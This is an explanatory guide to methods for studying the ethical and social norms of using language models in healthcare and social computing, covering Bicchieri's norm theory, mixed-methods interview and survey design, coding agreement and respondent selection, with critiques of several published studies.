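# How studies find the ethical and social norms for using language models in healthcare and social computing

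## What these studies try to find out

Hospitals, online communities and research groups use large language models, and the people affected have views about which uses are acceptable and under what conditions. These studies try to find those views and describe the norms behind them. A norm here is a shared expectation about what people, or systems acting among them, ought to do in a given situation.

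A hospital might want a language model to draft replies to the messages patients send through its online portal, to reduce workload. The number of messages patients write rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*. Many studies have assessed the quality of such drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 of them from 2023 to 2025. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies, or better, although clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a test in which health professionals, but no patients, compared chatbot and physician answers to 195 questions from a public forum. They preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of evaluations. Other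 evaluations measure time. The one that Overton (2026) summarised in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* found no drop in clinicians' after-hours work.

Before the hospital switches the tool on, it still has to decide whether it must tell patients that a language model wrote the draft. It also has to decide who must check the draft, which could be the doctor who signs it, a nurse, or nobody if the message only concerns an appointment. Better accuracy would not settle either question, because a patient can receive a correct answer and still object that nobody mentioned the model. Experts have not settled them either. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a hospital group's chief health information officer, a company's chief executive and a cardiologist at a US government research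 agency were still debating the first question. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* tentatively favors telling patients, and adds that doing so could affect trust. To find out what patients themselves expect, researchers at Duke University showed them different versions of such replies.

### The systems and the people around them

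A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text so that it can answer written requests in writing. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this type. The same model can summarise a medical record, answer a worried parent's question or write a forum post. This is one reason why a hospital learns little from asking whether people "accept" language models in general.

Social computing is the design and study of systems through which people interact, such as forums, social media and chat services. Members and moderators of online communities use language models within them, and researchers use the models to study those communities. In *Shaping the Emerging Norms of Using Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2023) list ways researchers already use them, from analysing survey answers to simulating how people might behave on a planned platform. They also ask what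 researchers should tell participants beforehand about the use of language models in such studies.

A stakeholder is anyone who uses a deployed system, is affected by it or is responsible for it. For the drafted messages, stakeholders include the patient, the doctor, the nurse who sorts the inbox, the relative who reads the portal on a patient's behalf, and the company that sells the software. These groups may well disagree, so asking only one of them reveals only that group's expectations.

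### Bicchieri's account of social norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), explains social norms through the expectations and preferences of the people who follow them. Her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, sets out the conditions formally. Let R be a rule of behaviour, S a type of situation and P a population. In the hospital's case, R could be "tell the patient when a language model drafted the reply", S the moment when a clinician sends such a reply, and P the hospital's clinicians. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

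1. Each of these people knows that R exists and applies to S.
2. Each of them prefers to follow R in S, on condition that he or she believes (a) that enough of P follows R, and (b) that enough of P expects him or her to follow it. For some people (b) has to include the possibility of reward or punishment.

Belief (a) is an *empirical expectation* and belief (b) is a *normative expectation*. Bicchieri adds that S must involve both some conflict of interest and a possible joint gain. The hospital's case plausibly fits, because a clinician who includes a line about the model may lose a little of a patient's trust, while all clinicians gain if patients can trust that nobody hides the model's role.

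Bicchieri's definition has two consequences for survey design. First, a norm can exist without anyone following it. Suppose 80 of 100 clinicians would tell patients about the model if they believed that their colleagues did so and expected it of them, but none of the 80 believes this. By Bicchieri's definition, the norm may well exist even though no clinician tells patients. Second, no fixed percentage turns an opinion into a norm. Bicchieri leaves "sufficiently large" open because it varies with the norm and because each person has their own threshold.

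The conditional part is the hardest to measure. Bicchieri's teaching slides, *Measuring Social Norms* (2016), do it by asking respondents to imagine a community where either 90% or 10% of people follow a rule, and either 90% or 10% think it wrong to break it. Respondents say what they would do in each of the four combinations. A clinician who would tell patients in all four acts from conviction or habit, whatever colleagues do. If the clinician's answer changes, he or she is responding to a social norm, or at least to other people's example. The slides also cite experiments in which people's beliefs about what others do conflicted with their beliefs about what others approve of, and the beliefs about what others do had more influence. If that holds in hospitals, junior doctors will soon stop following a disclosure policy that they see senior doctors ignore.

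### Five things that surveys confuse

Much of the trouble in this field comes from questions that sound alike but measure different things. The table lists five of these things, each with a question that a researcher could ask a clinician at the hospital. The last two questions adapt wording that *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) proposed for surveys on child marriage.

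| What the question measures | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Attitude: a person's own judgement of something | "How acceptable do you personally find it to send a drafted reply without telling the patient that a language model wrote the draft?" |
| Preference: what a person would choose, all things considered | "You have a sound draft in front of you. Would you send it with a line saying that a language model wrote it, or without that line?" |
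| Intention: what a person plans to do | "Over the next month, do you intend to add such a line to the drafted replies you send?" |
| Empirical expectation: a belief about what others do | "Out of 100 clinicians at this hospital who send drafted replies, how many add such a line?" |
| Normative expectation: a belief about what others think one ought to do | "Out of 100 clinicians at this hospital, how many think that a colleague who sends a drafted reply ought to add such a line?" |

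Bicchieri calls an attitude a personal normative belief when it takes the form of one person's "ought" ("doctors should tell patients"). People can act against their attitudes. The standard example, in *Theory and practice of social norms interventions*, is a churchgoer who dislikes going to church but goes because people who matter expect it. Bicchieri uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, which may differ from what a person likes. A doctor may find the line about the model fussy and still prefer to add it, given what colleagues would think. In the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which Bicchieri's slides reproduce, an intention depends on attitude, perceived social pressure and how much control people think they have. A doctor who favours disclosure may not intend to disclose because the portal has no place for the line.

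Surveys on language models often ask only for people's personal judgements. In *Understanding The Concerns and Choices of The Public*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked 214 people recruited through social media whether it is reasonable for doctors to use language models. Half agreed for diagnosis and treatment, and 65% for auxiliary work such as writing medical records. These answers are useful, but the team did not ask respondents what they thought other patients or doctors expected. One interviewee's judgement also differed from her preference. She could understand doctors using ChatGPT for records, but did not want them to do it in front of her because it made the doctor seem unprofessional.

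Researchers in older fields often make the same mistake. According to *Evaluating the communities care program*, attempts to measure norms about gender-based violence had captured beliefs and attitudes instead. In *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, the economists Görges and Nosenzo (2020) discuss a European poll in which 44% of respondents said that a woman's most important role is to care for her home and family. Policymakers had used the figure to argue that a gender norm holds down women's employment. Görges and Nosenzo reply that neither the poll nor the employment figures can establish this, because a norm rests on what people believe *others* approve of, and lower pay or different tastes could also keep women's employment low. It also matters who the others are. *Psychometric validation of a novel community norms measure among youth* warns that a question that names no reference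 group measures a personal belief, which is why the last two sample questions specify "clinicians at this hospital" rather than "people".

Treating the average attitude as the norm can sometimes do much harm, because people misjudge what others think. Bicchieri recalls a study from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. In a bargaining experiment that Bicchieri and colleagues describe, 52% of the players receiving offers considered a coin flip a fair way to divide money, while the players making offers guessed 79% on average. Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues that games of this family do not measure any single well-defined quantity and that their results are best interpreted within the setting of each experiment,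 so the size of that gap is not evidence about hospitals. It is much harder to dispute that such gaps occur. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately reject what they think the others support, and publishing the true figures can help end it.

The hospital's plans determine which of the five it needs. If management intends to write and enforce a rule, patients' attitudes are the more important evidence. If it hopes clinicians will tell patients without being checked, it needs to know what clinicians expect of one another.

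### Written rules, unwritten norms and ethical principles

Some norms are written down, such as a professional code for doctors, a hospital policy, or the rules at the top of a forum. Bicchieri uses the term "social norm" only for informal norms, whose penalties range from gossip to open censure and ostracism. Studies of language models need both kinds. Written norms are easy to collect, but they can be a poor guide to what people do. Bicchieri gives the example of a country where bribery is common even though the law forbids it and many people condemn it.

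Unwritten norms are harder to see, especially prohibitions. If no clinician at the hospital ever sends a draft without reading it, an observer cannot tell whether colleagues would condemn doing so or the software blocks it. Researchers have to ask, or wait for someone to break the norm. That happened in January 2023, when Koko, a company offering mental health services, tested replies generated with the language model GPT-3 on thousands of its users, and a co-founder described the test on Twitter. As Shen and colleagues recount, critics questioned the consent process, the use of an unproven technology on real users and any use of AI in such a service. The co-founder later clarified that users knew a bot had co-written the messages, but this did not resolve all the concerns, so at least some critics expected more than disclosure.

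An ethical principle, such as respect for a patient's right to make informed decisions, is a claim about what is right that people defend with reasons, while a norm is a fact about what some group expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites racial segregation and loyalty within the Mafia as norms that groups held at great cost to others. Even if every patient surveyed were content with undisclosed drafts, the hospital would still have to ask whether hiding them is right. The difference between norms and principles becomes pressing when findings are turned into rules.

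### From a planned use to a tested rule

For the hospital, the work has six steps. Researchers first define which messages the model drafts, who reads the drafts, and what the patient sees. They then look for norms that might apply by interviewing stakeholders and reading codes and records, because a questionnaire can only cover what its writers have thought of. Next, they measure how widely people hold each norm and what it depends on. They then compare groups, since nurses and patients, or younger and older patients, may expect different things. The hospital writes rules from the results. Finally, it checks whether the model and staff follow the rules and whether the people affected find the outcome acceptable.

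No single method covers all six steps. The sample sizes below are rough ranges, and good studies fall outside them.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Usual sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Which norms people raise unprompted, with their reasons and exceptions | How common a view is | 10 to 40 people |
| Questionnaires | How many respondents hold a stated view | Views nobody thought to ask about | 200 to several thousand people |
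| Scenario experiments, in which respondents rate short situations whose features vary at random | Which feature changes a judgement, and by how much | Whether people would react the same way in real life | A few hundred to a few thousand people |
| Choice experiments, in which respondents choose repeatedly between options | How much of one good people give up for another | Whether they find any of the options acceptable, unless they may refuse them all | A few hundred to about 2,000 people |
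| Community records, such as forum rules and complaints | What members wrote down, punished or protested against | The views of members who stay silent | Hundreds to many thousands of posts or communities |
| Deliberation, in which participants hear evidence and argue | What people conclude once they know more | What the wider public thinks without that preparation | A dozen to about 150 people |

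Smaller samples can reveal details that larger ones miss. In Xiao and colleagues' survey, half of respondents accepted diagnosis with a language model, but only the 17 interviews showed what conditions people attached. One participant would accept it only if the doctor explained why the diagnosis was correct, and another only for rare diseases, because they thought a doctor ought to know the common ones.

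## Interviewing stakeholders and combining interviews with a survey

Interviews and questionnaires each capture things the other misses, so many researchers use both. A mixed-methods study collects both kinds of data and draws conclusions from the two together. Each kind of data, with its analysis, is called a *strand*. Researchers can easily run two strands without ever combining them. *Realist explanatory theory building method for social epidemiology*, a protocol for research on postnatal depression, cites the methodologist Robert Yin's warning that different methods may then only "sit in parallel".

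### Three basic designs

*Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* distinguishes three basic designs by their purpose. In one, the *exploratory sequential* design, researchers interview people first and use the findings to write a survey. *How to … do mixed‐methods research* gives the example of Fisher and colleagues, who studied how hospital pharmacists prescribe. They questioned 27 people, alone or in focus groups, sorted the answers into themes, and turned the themes into items for a survey of 274 people. This design suits a hospital that does not yet know what its patients might object to. It is slow because the team must finish analysing the interviews before writing the questionnaire. The survey will also probably miss any norm that no interviewee mentions.

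In an *explanatory sequential* design, the survey comes first and interviews explain its results. *How to … do mixed‐methods research* describes a study that gave 361 nurses questionnaires about continuing education and then interviewed 25 nurses. This order is useful when a survey produces a result that researchers cannot explain. If 40% of a hospital's patients rejected drafted replies, researchers could interview some of them to learn whether they object to the language model, to the hospital's silence about it, or to the company that supplies it. *Mixed methods in pre-hospital research* points out that conclusions from the first, quantitative phase offer little depth. The design also depends on the survey having asked about the right norms.

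In a *convergent* design, researchers run the interviews and the survey at about the same time and then compare the results. This is the quickest option, and it may be the only practical one if the hospital is about to start using the tool. The comparison only works if the interviews and the survey cover the same topics. *How do community-based eye care practitioners approach depression* ensured this by basing its interview questions on the topics of three questionnaire scales. The drawback is that anything unexpected in the interviews comes too late to go into the survey.

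When studying norms for language models, it is usually better to start with interviews than with a survey, because the uses are new and researchers have few tested survey questions to borrow.

### The topic guide

Most interviews in this field are semi-structured. The interviewer works from a topic guide, a list of subjects and questions to cover, but can change the order and follow up on interesting answers. For *Factors Influencing Adoption of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff and patients at Chinese hospitals. The 30- to 45-minute interviews covered the benefits and risks of language models; trust, accuracy and privacy; accountability and ethical safeguards; and the likely effect on communication between patients and clinicians.

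An interview guide should invite people to describe the topic in their own words before it introduces the researcher's terms. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States about "agentic" AI in healthcare, meaning systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with little supervision. The study was not about language models specifically. The interviewers began by asking participants what they understood by agency, and the differences between their answers became one of the main findings. If the interviewers had started with a definition, they might have missed this disagreement. They asked everyone the same core questions about definitions, trust and the future, then asked developers more about technical capability and clinicians more about daily use. At the hospital,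 an interviewer could ask patients what they think happens between sending a message and getting a reply before mentioning a language model.

Interviewers learn most by asking about concrete incidents. A general question such as "Should doctors check what a language model writes?" is easy to answer with a yes, but a question about a real event gets people to describe what happened, what bothered them and what they did about it. Xiao and colleagues asked interviewees for a specific example of using a language model for health information, and later for specific mistakes they had noticed. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed people with mental health disorders about recent conversations with chatbots and about times they had chosen not to use one. Asking about those times is especially good for finding norms, because decisions not to use a chatbot often show which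 uses a person considers unacceptable.

The hospital's interviewer could start with "Tell me about the last reply from the hospital that bothered you" and then ask three follow-up questions:

- What should the doctor have done instead?
- Would other patients here see it the same way?
- Would it have been all right in a different kind of message?

Interviews can identify a possible rule, what the speaker believes others expect, and the conditions under which the rule applies. Interviewers often don't ask what others expect, so they learn only the speaker's own attitude. An interviewer can ask a forum moderator about all three by discussing the last machine-written post the moderator removed.

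Researchers should also test the interview guide before using it. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) studied German doctors training as general practitioners. They first had people think aloud while answering the draft questions, which shows where a question confuses them. They then piloted the guide with two interviewees, whom they left out of the sample, and made small changes.

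### From a remark to a survey item

After transcribing the interviews, researchers *code* them, which means attaching short labels, or codes, to passages so that they can find and compare similar remarks. In open coding, they draw the codes from the text itself, and in axial coding, they then work out how the codes relate to each other. Some teams also start with a few fixed categories. Dreher and colleagues took their main categories from the research questions and added finer ones as they read. Whenever a new code appeared, they checked all the earlier interviews for it. They ended up with five main categories, 17 subcategories and 58 codes.

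The following example shows how one remark could travel from an interview into a survey. The remark and everything made from it are invented.

1. **Remark.** A patient says: "For a repeat prescription I don't care who writes it. But with my scan results, the doctor had better have read it before I do."
2. **Codes.** The researcher labels the first sentence "routine request: author doesn't matter" and the second "test results: doctor reads first".
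3. **Conditional norm.** The researcher writes the second code out as a rule with its condition: "When a drafted reply contains test results, a doctor ought to read it before the patient receives it." So far this is only a candidate, since it rests on one patient's attitude.
4. **Search for exceptions.** The researcher looks through the other transcripts for people who disagree or who draw the line elsewhere, for example only at abnormal results.
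5. **Survey items.** "A language model has drafted a reply that contains your scan results. How acceptable would it be for the hospital to send it before a doctor has read it?" A twin item replaces the scan results with a repeat prescription. A third item asks how many out of 100 patients at the hospital would say that a doctor ought to read the scan results first.

A researcher can easily lose the condition when turning the remark into a survey question. If the researcher had coded the remark as "wants human oversight", the survey would have asked whether patients want human oversight. Nearly everyone would probably have said yes, and the hospital would still not know whether a doctor has to read replies about repeat prescriptions.

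### Do the coders agree?

Coding involves judgement, so many teams have two people code the same material independently. They can then measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether to apply the code "doctor reads first" to each one. Both apply it to 30 passages, neither applies it to 60, and each applies it alone to five. They agree on 90 passages, so pₒ is 0.90. Each uses the code 35 times, so pₑ is 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.545. Kappa is then 0.355 / 0.455, or about 0.78.

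Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare codes. If two coders read 100 passages, and both apply a code to two of them, neither applies it to 92, and each alone applies it to three, they agree on 94% of the passages but kappa is only about 0.37. A high kappa shows that two coders used the codes in the same way, but the codes may still miss what interviewees meant. For example, two coders who both reduce every remark to "wants human oversight" will agree very well.

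Yang and colleagues report an agreement score (kappa) of 0.82. Other teams settled disagreements through discussion. Dreher and colleagues had two researchers analyse the material separately and brought in a third when they could not agree. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues had two people code only a subset of the transcripts and discuss the differences. Purohit and Heuer used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats themes as partly the researcher's own interpretation. An agreement score would make little sense for this approach, so they describe how their own backgrounds may have shaped their reading. One of them coded the interviews and discussed the codes with the other every week.

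Readers of such a study have to rely more on the quotations. This study attributes one remark about avoiding chatbots in socially complex situations to participant 8 in the text but to participant 10 in a table. The theme does not depend on the attribution, but such details are worth checking. Some teams now use language models for part of the coding, which creates further problems.

### Deciding when to stop

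Researchers usually stop interviewing when they reach *saturation*, the point at which new interviews no longer produce new themes. Yang and colleagues reached it after about 25 of their 30 interviews, and Dreher and colleagues after 17.

A study can reach saturation and still miss less common views. Suppose a hospital interviews 15 randomly chosen patients, and a tenth of all its patients hold a certain view and would mention it if interviewed. The chance that at least one of the 15 mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. For a view that one patient in twenty holds, the chance is 54%. Real interview samples are rarely random, and people do not mention everything they think, so the true chances may well be lower. When a study has two groups, researchers should check for saturation in each group separately. Yang, for example, had 15 interviews with professionals and 15 with patients or caregivers.

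Saturation also applies only to the kind of people who took part. Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees and interviewed 17. All 17 used AI, 15 of them at least several times a week. They acknowledge that they could not recruit anyone who had not used AI tools. More interviews with frequent users would not have shown what norms lead other trainees to avoid AI.

### A study from the early years of ChatGPT

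The study by Xiao and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. The survey ran from December 2023 to March 2024, and the interviewers asked participants whether they used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4. People's views of what a language model can safely do may have changed since then. The study is still a good example of how interview and survey findings can conflict without anyone investigating why.

The team advertised the survey on X, Reddit and Discord, and removed duplicates and responses that looked automated. Most of the 214 respondents were between 20 and 39. The team found its 17 interviewees through Twitter, WeChat and personal contacts. All of them were in their twenties, most were students, and all had used language models for health questions. Both groups were convenience samples of people who were easy to reach and chose to answer, so neither can represent the public.

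Although half of the survey respondents accepted diagnosis and treatment with a language model, most interviewees did not accept diagnosis, and some of the rest attached the conditions described earlier. There are at least four possible reasons for the difference:

- The survey item mentioned no conditions. Only 22% of respondents disagreed with it, which leaves about 28% in the middle, and some of them may have meant "it depends".
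- The survey asked about doctors treating conditions in general, while the interviewers asked about doctors using a language model "to diagnose you".
- The survey item combined diagnosis with treatment.
- The two samples consisted of different people.

The team did not examine any of these explanations and only described the issue as controversial in both strands. On another question, 56% of survey respondents agreed that patients who first consult a language model can help the doctor make a better diagnosis, compared with nearly everyone who discussed the point in the interviews. The team described the two strands as consistent on this question in the results section but contrasted them in the discussion section.

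The interviews did add a norm that is important for a hospital deciding about disclosure. Several participants suggested that doctors should tell patients about the language model and get their agreement before using it for diagnosis. The norm has a clear condition, but it appears only in the discussion section, without a quotation. The interviewers also asked who should be accountable for any serious harm, but the results section does not report the answers.

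The team only partly integrated the interviews and the survey. It organised its findings by research question and put percentages next to interview remarks, which is better than writing two separate reports. It also says that it took interview results into account when designing the survey. However, the survey's questions about doctors included none of the conditions that interviewees had set. With one more item, such as "It is reasonable if the doctor explains why the diagnosis is correct", the team could have found out how many respondents shared a condition raised in one interview.

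### A survey and 30 interviews in Chinese hospitals

Yang and colleagues ran a larger study with a convergent design. They surveyed 240 health professionals and 480 patients or caregivers at five large hospitals in four Chinese provinces between August 2024 and March 2025. They chose 15 of the professionals and 15 of the patients or caregivers to interview, looking for a mix of backgrounds and digital skills.

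The survey measured people's willingness to use language models for medical information and decision support, which is an intention rather than a norm. It found that 116 (48%) of the professionals and 187 (39%) of the patients and caregivers were willing. The team then used logistic regression to find which predictors were associated with willingness. This method gives an *odds ratio* for each predictor. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of being willing double when the predictor goes up by one unit, and a ratio below 1 means that they fall.

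Among professionals, the odds ratio was 5.61 for having used a language model before, 1.56 for feeling clear about legal responsibility, and 0.72 for privacy concerns. The odds ratio for trust was 3.78 among professionals and 36.34 among patients and caregivers. The team concluded that trust is the most important factor for both groups.

That conclusion is not safe, because the article's tables contradict each other. One table gives patients and caregivers an average score of 2.83 for trust and 2.61 for usefulness. Another splits the same people into willing and unwilling groups, and averaging those groups' scores, weighted by size, gives 2.62 for trust and 2.83 for usefulness. The professionals' figures show the same reversal. The labels for trust and usefulness were evidently swapped somewhere, and the very large odds ratio may belong to usefulness. A hospital that spent its budget on building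 trust because of this study could therefore be working on the wrong problem. The tables also disagree on how many patients and caregivers had already used a language model, with 125 in one and 211 in the other.

The interviews produced 11 themes. Professionals talked about misinformation, privacy, accountability and the need for training, and wanted the tools to fit into their existing work. Patients and caregivers wanted plain-language explanations, reassurance and help with understanding medical information. People in either group who raised risks often also called for oversight and safeguards. These calls are closer to a norm than anything in the survey because they concern what hospitals ought to do. The article's text does not quote the interviewees, so readers cannot see exactly what conditions they had in mind.

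The team combined the survey and interview results only in its discussion section, where it argued that the statistics show what matters and the interviews show why. That is a reasonable way to use the two methods, but the team did not go through the results one at a time, which a table could have helped it do.

### Putting the results side by side

A *joint display* is a table or figure that presents quantitative and qualitative results together with a conclusion drawn from both, called a meta-inference. According to *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods*, the most common kind puts the results side by side. Joint displays are rare in some fields. *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors*, a review of research methods, found only three studies with tables that worked as joint displays.

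The eye care study describes four possible outcomes of such a comparison. In *confirmation*, both strands lead to the same interpretation. In *complementarity*, they lead to different conclusions that do not conflict. In *expansion*, they overlap on a central theme and one or both add something further. In *discordance*, they conflict.

The table below applies this to the findings of Yang and colleagues. It leaves out trust and usefulness because of the problem with the labels. The team did not publish such a table, and the last column gives possible interpretations rather than the team's findings.

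| Topic | Survey result | Interview theme | What the two suggest together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility | Professionals who felt clearer about it were more often willing (odds ratio 1.56) | Professionals were concerned about accountability | Confirmation. Possible norm: a hospital ought to say who answers for errors before staff use the tool |
| Privacy | Professionals were more concerned than patients and caregivers (3.23 against 2.72 out of 5) | Professionals worried about liability for data and about audits; patients and caregivers feared misuse or accidental disclosure | Expansion. The same word covers different worries, so a survey needs separate questions |
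| Education | 10% of willing patients and caregivers had only primary schooling or less, against 29% of the others | People with weaker digital skills wanted plain-language explanations | Complementarity. Some of the unwilling may need a clearer explanation and have no objection in principle |
| Experience | Professionals who had used a language model were more often willing (odds ratio 5.61) | Professionals wanted training and a structured introduction | Complementarity. Possible norm: a hospital ought to train staff first. The survey cannot show whether experience makes people willing or willing people try the tools |

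Each possible norm in the last column could become an item in a later survey. The hospital would also change how it asks about privacy, based on the second row.

*Applying mixed methods to pilot feasibility studies to inform intervention trials* warns against using joint displays only to check whether the qualitative and quantitative results agree. Disagreement can be more informative. In a joint display of Xiao's study, the row on diagnosis would put "50% find it reasonable" next to "most interviewees do not accept it". To fill in the last cell, the team would have had to explain the difference or go back and ask people.

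### The conditions people attach

Two interview studies from 2026 show what kinds of conditions come up when people already use language models. Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom, aged 21 to 62, who reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and had recently used a language model for support. The interviews lasted about an hour on average. Many participants valued being able to get help at once, without waiting for an appointment or worrying about being judged. They also set limits:

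- A language model is suitable for mild or moderate distress, such as everyday worries and intrusive thoughts. A suicidal crisis or severe trauma calls for a person.
- It is unsuitable for socially complicated problems, and it cannot replace a lasting relationship with a therapist.
- Guidelines and clear routes to human help are better than a ban.
- Users should be able to choose what the system remembers about them.

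One participant went further and said that people who had never had therapy should not consult ChatGPT. This view may partly reflect the sample, since all 20 participants had been in therapy. The researchers also excluded people with diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, so these limits do not describe what people with those conditions would want.

The limits are also partly about situations that participants had only imagined. One said that she would need a human "if I was actively suicidal". Another described a real event, in which she had turned to ChatGPT because she was desperate and did not want to lean on her friends. When she told it that she was really low, it told her to call her doctor, which she found helpful. A rule that kept chatbots out of every serious situation would have blocked that exchange, unlike a rule that required them to direct people to human help.

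Participants largely saw being careful about what they told a chatbot as their own responsibility. Purohit and Heuer disagree and argue that companies, regulators and health systems should carry more of it. Their argument is sound, since a person in distress may struggle to judge how serious the problem is. But this is the researchers' ethical position, and a hospital should not report it as the participants' expectation.

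The German trainees in the study by Dreher and colleagues set different conditions for using language models. They used the models mostly to look for possible diagnoses and to check questions about medication, often on their own devices and with free software. Many considered this acceptable only if they entered no information that could identify a patient. They also insisted that the doctor must make the decision and remain responsible for it, and cannot use the AI's answer as an excuse. They checked answers against guidelines and reference works. Several thought an AI system should never make decisions about values or about a patient's life. One would share responsibility with a manufacturer, but only if the manufacturer took on legal liability.

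One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded", but three participants admitted that a model's answers had strongly influenced them or nearly had. Trainees also said that they needed medical knowledge to notice mistakes, and that they often had no senior colleague at hand. A norm that doctors must check the output is therefore hardest to follow for those with the least experience. A hospital that adopts this norm should also make sure that junior doctors have someone to ask.

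### Leading questions

Interviewers can easily suggest the answer they expect. The interview guide that Xiao and colleagues used has a question about the advantages of language models over doctors, followed by "Why would you rather go to LLMs than go to a doctor?" The second question assumes that the interviewee prefers the model, but all of the participants said they would go to a hospital if they felt seriously ill. A neutral version would be "Think of the last time you had a question about your health. Whom or what did you ask first, and why?"

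Questions about norms carry an extra risk of biased answers, because people want to appear responsible. A doctor who is asked "Do you always check what the model writes?" knows which answer is expected. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that this pressure may have affected what trainees said about their use of AI. Asking about the last time a doctor had too little time to check may get a more honest answer, and also shows when people consider it excusable to break the rule.

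### People who have never used the tool

People's firm views about a tool they have never tried matter, especially if they are patients who will have no choice, but they are poor evidence of how people will judge the tool once they use it daily. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg, 2025) shows how much those views can change. It draws on 30 interviews with 20 clinicians at a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, Canada. Ten took part in a pilot and gave interviews before and after it. The other ten gave one interview each.

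In the pilot, occupational therapists used language models to turn their rough notes into formal records of each visit. They tried Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks, then a small model that a technical team had trained on the centre's records for another three weeks. Many began with high hopes, but several were disappointed afterwards. One therapist said the tool had not saved her time, and another ended up writing half to three quarters of the notes without it. Some therapists first wrote a tidier version of their rough notes just for the model, which meant doing most of the work themselves.

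Using the tool also revealed norms that would have been hard to predict. One therapist noticed that when she wrote that a child was anxious, the tool changed this to say that the child *has anxiety*. She said she could not write that. The change made her observation sound like a diagnosis. Asking therapists about "accuracy" before they used the tool would probably have shown only that they wanted notes to be accurate. Other therapists objected that the text no longer sounded like them, or felt pressured to use the tool when it did not suit the situation.

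The models in this pilot are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but the method is still worth copying. A hospital writing a rule about drafted replies could first interview a few clinicians and patients before and after they try the tool on test messages. If that is not possible, researchers should at least record who has used such a tool and report the answers of users and non-users separately.

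### Counting themes

Many interview studies state how many participants raised each theme, but these counts are not survey results. Dreher and colleagues report that ten of 17 trainees set the condition that no patient data should go into the model. This does not show that 59% of German trainees hold this norm, or that the other seven reject it. Those seven may have thought it too obvious to mention, or the interview may have moved on to other topics. Even if the 17 had been a random sample and had all answered the same question, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 78%.

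The groups in these counts can overlap. The same study lists 12 trainees who had experienced false or invented information from a model and five who had noticed little or none, and Participant 2 is on both lists. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a person can say both things in a long interview. Such counts show how many trainees made a certain remark. To find out how many think that patient data must stay out of the model, researchers would have to ask all of them that question in the same words.

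## Choosing respondents and writing the questionnaire

Once interviews have produced a list of possible norms, a questionnaire can show how many people hold each one. The result depends heavily on whom the researchers ask and how they word the questions, and they can rarely fix a mistake in either after collecting the answers.

### Listing the stakeholders

Researchers can list the stakeholders of a deployment most easily by following one case through it. Besides the patient, relative, nurse, doctor and software company, a drafted reply involves the managers who chose the tool, other clinicians who later rely on the exchange in the patient's record, and a regulator who may have to investigate if the tool causes harm. At each step, researchers should ask who does the work, who suffers if it goes wrong and who is accountable for it. They should also look for people who are not part of the case,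 such as patients who phone the hospital because they cannot use the portal.

Most researchers choose clinicians as respondents. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Hogg, Al-Zubaidy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 111 qualitative studies of clinical AI from 2014 to 2021, before the current language models. Of the 1,721 excerpts it analyzed, 70% came from health professionals, 11.4% from patients, carers and the public, and 3.4% from regulators and policy makers. Studies that include patients may not record their views. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* (2025) covers 86 studies of AI for taking medical histories and sorting patients by urgency. Many had patients as subjects, but only one reported what patients thought of the system.

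A hospital that surveys only doctors can miss concerns that matter to other staff. In *Investigating expectations and needs regarding the use of large language models*, Vladika, Fichtl and Matthes (2026) surveyed 70 medical students, 36 physicians and 14 administrative staff at university clinics in Bavaria. The administrative staff ranked the effect on staffing as their greatest concern, while physicians and students ranked it last, though 14 people cannot represent all administrators.

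Eligibility rules can also exclude people whose views matter. *Perspectives and Experiences With Large Language Models in Health Care* (Sumner, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed health workers, students and academics in Singapore in 2023. In the analysis, 749 of 845 people (89%) agreed that healthcare should use language models. The team had excluded 95 people who had never heard of such models. If those 95 had been included and had all disagreed, the figure would have been 80%. They may well have had no opinion yet, but some will have to work with the tools.

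### How the recruiting channel shapes the answer

A mailing list reaches people who have signed up for something or work for a particular employer. Sumner and colleagues used a health system's email lists and encouraged recipients to pass the survey on, so they could not know how many people saw it.

Online panels consist of people who have agreed to receive surveys. *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* (2025) reports answers from 1,005 members of a website for doctors. The researchers balanced the sample by region but could not calculate a response rate, and women were under-represented.

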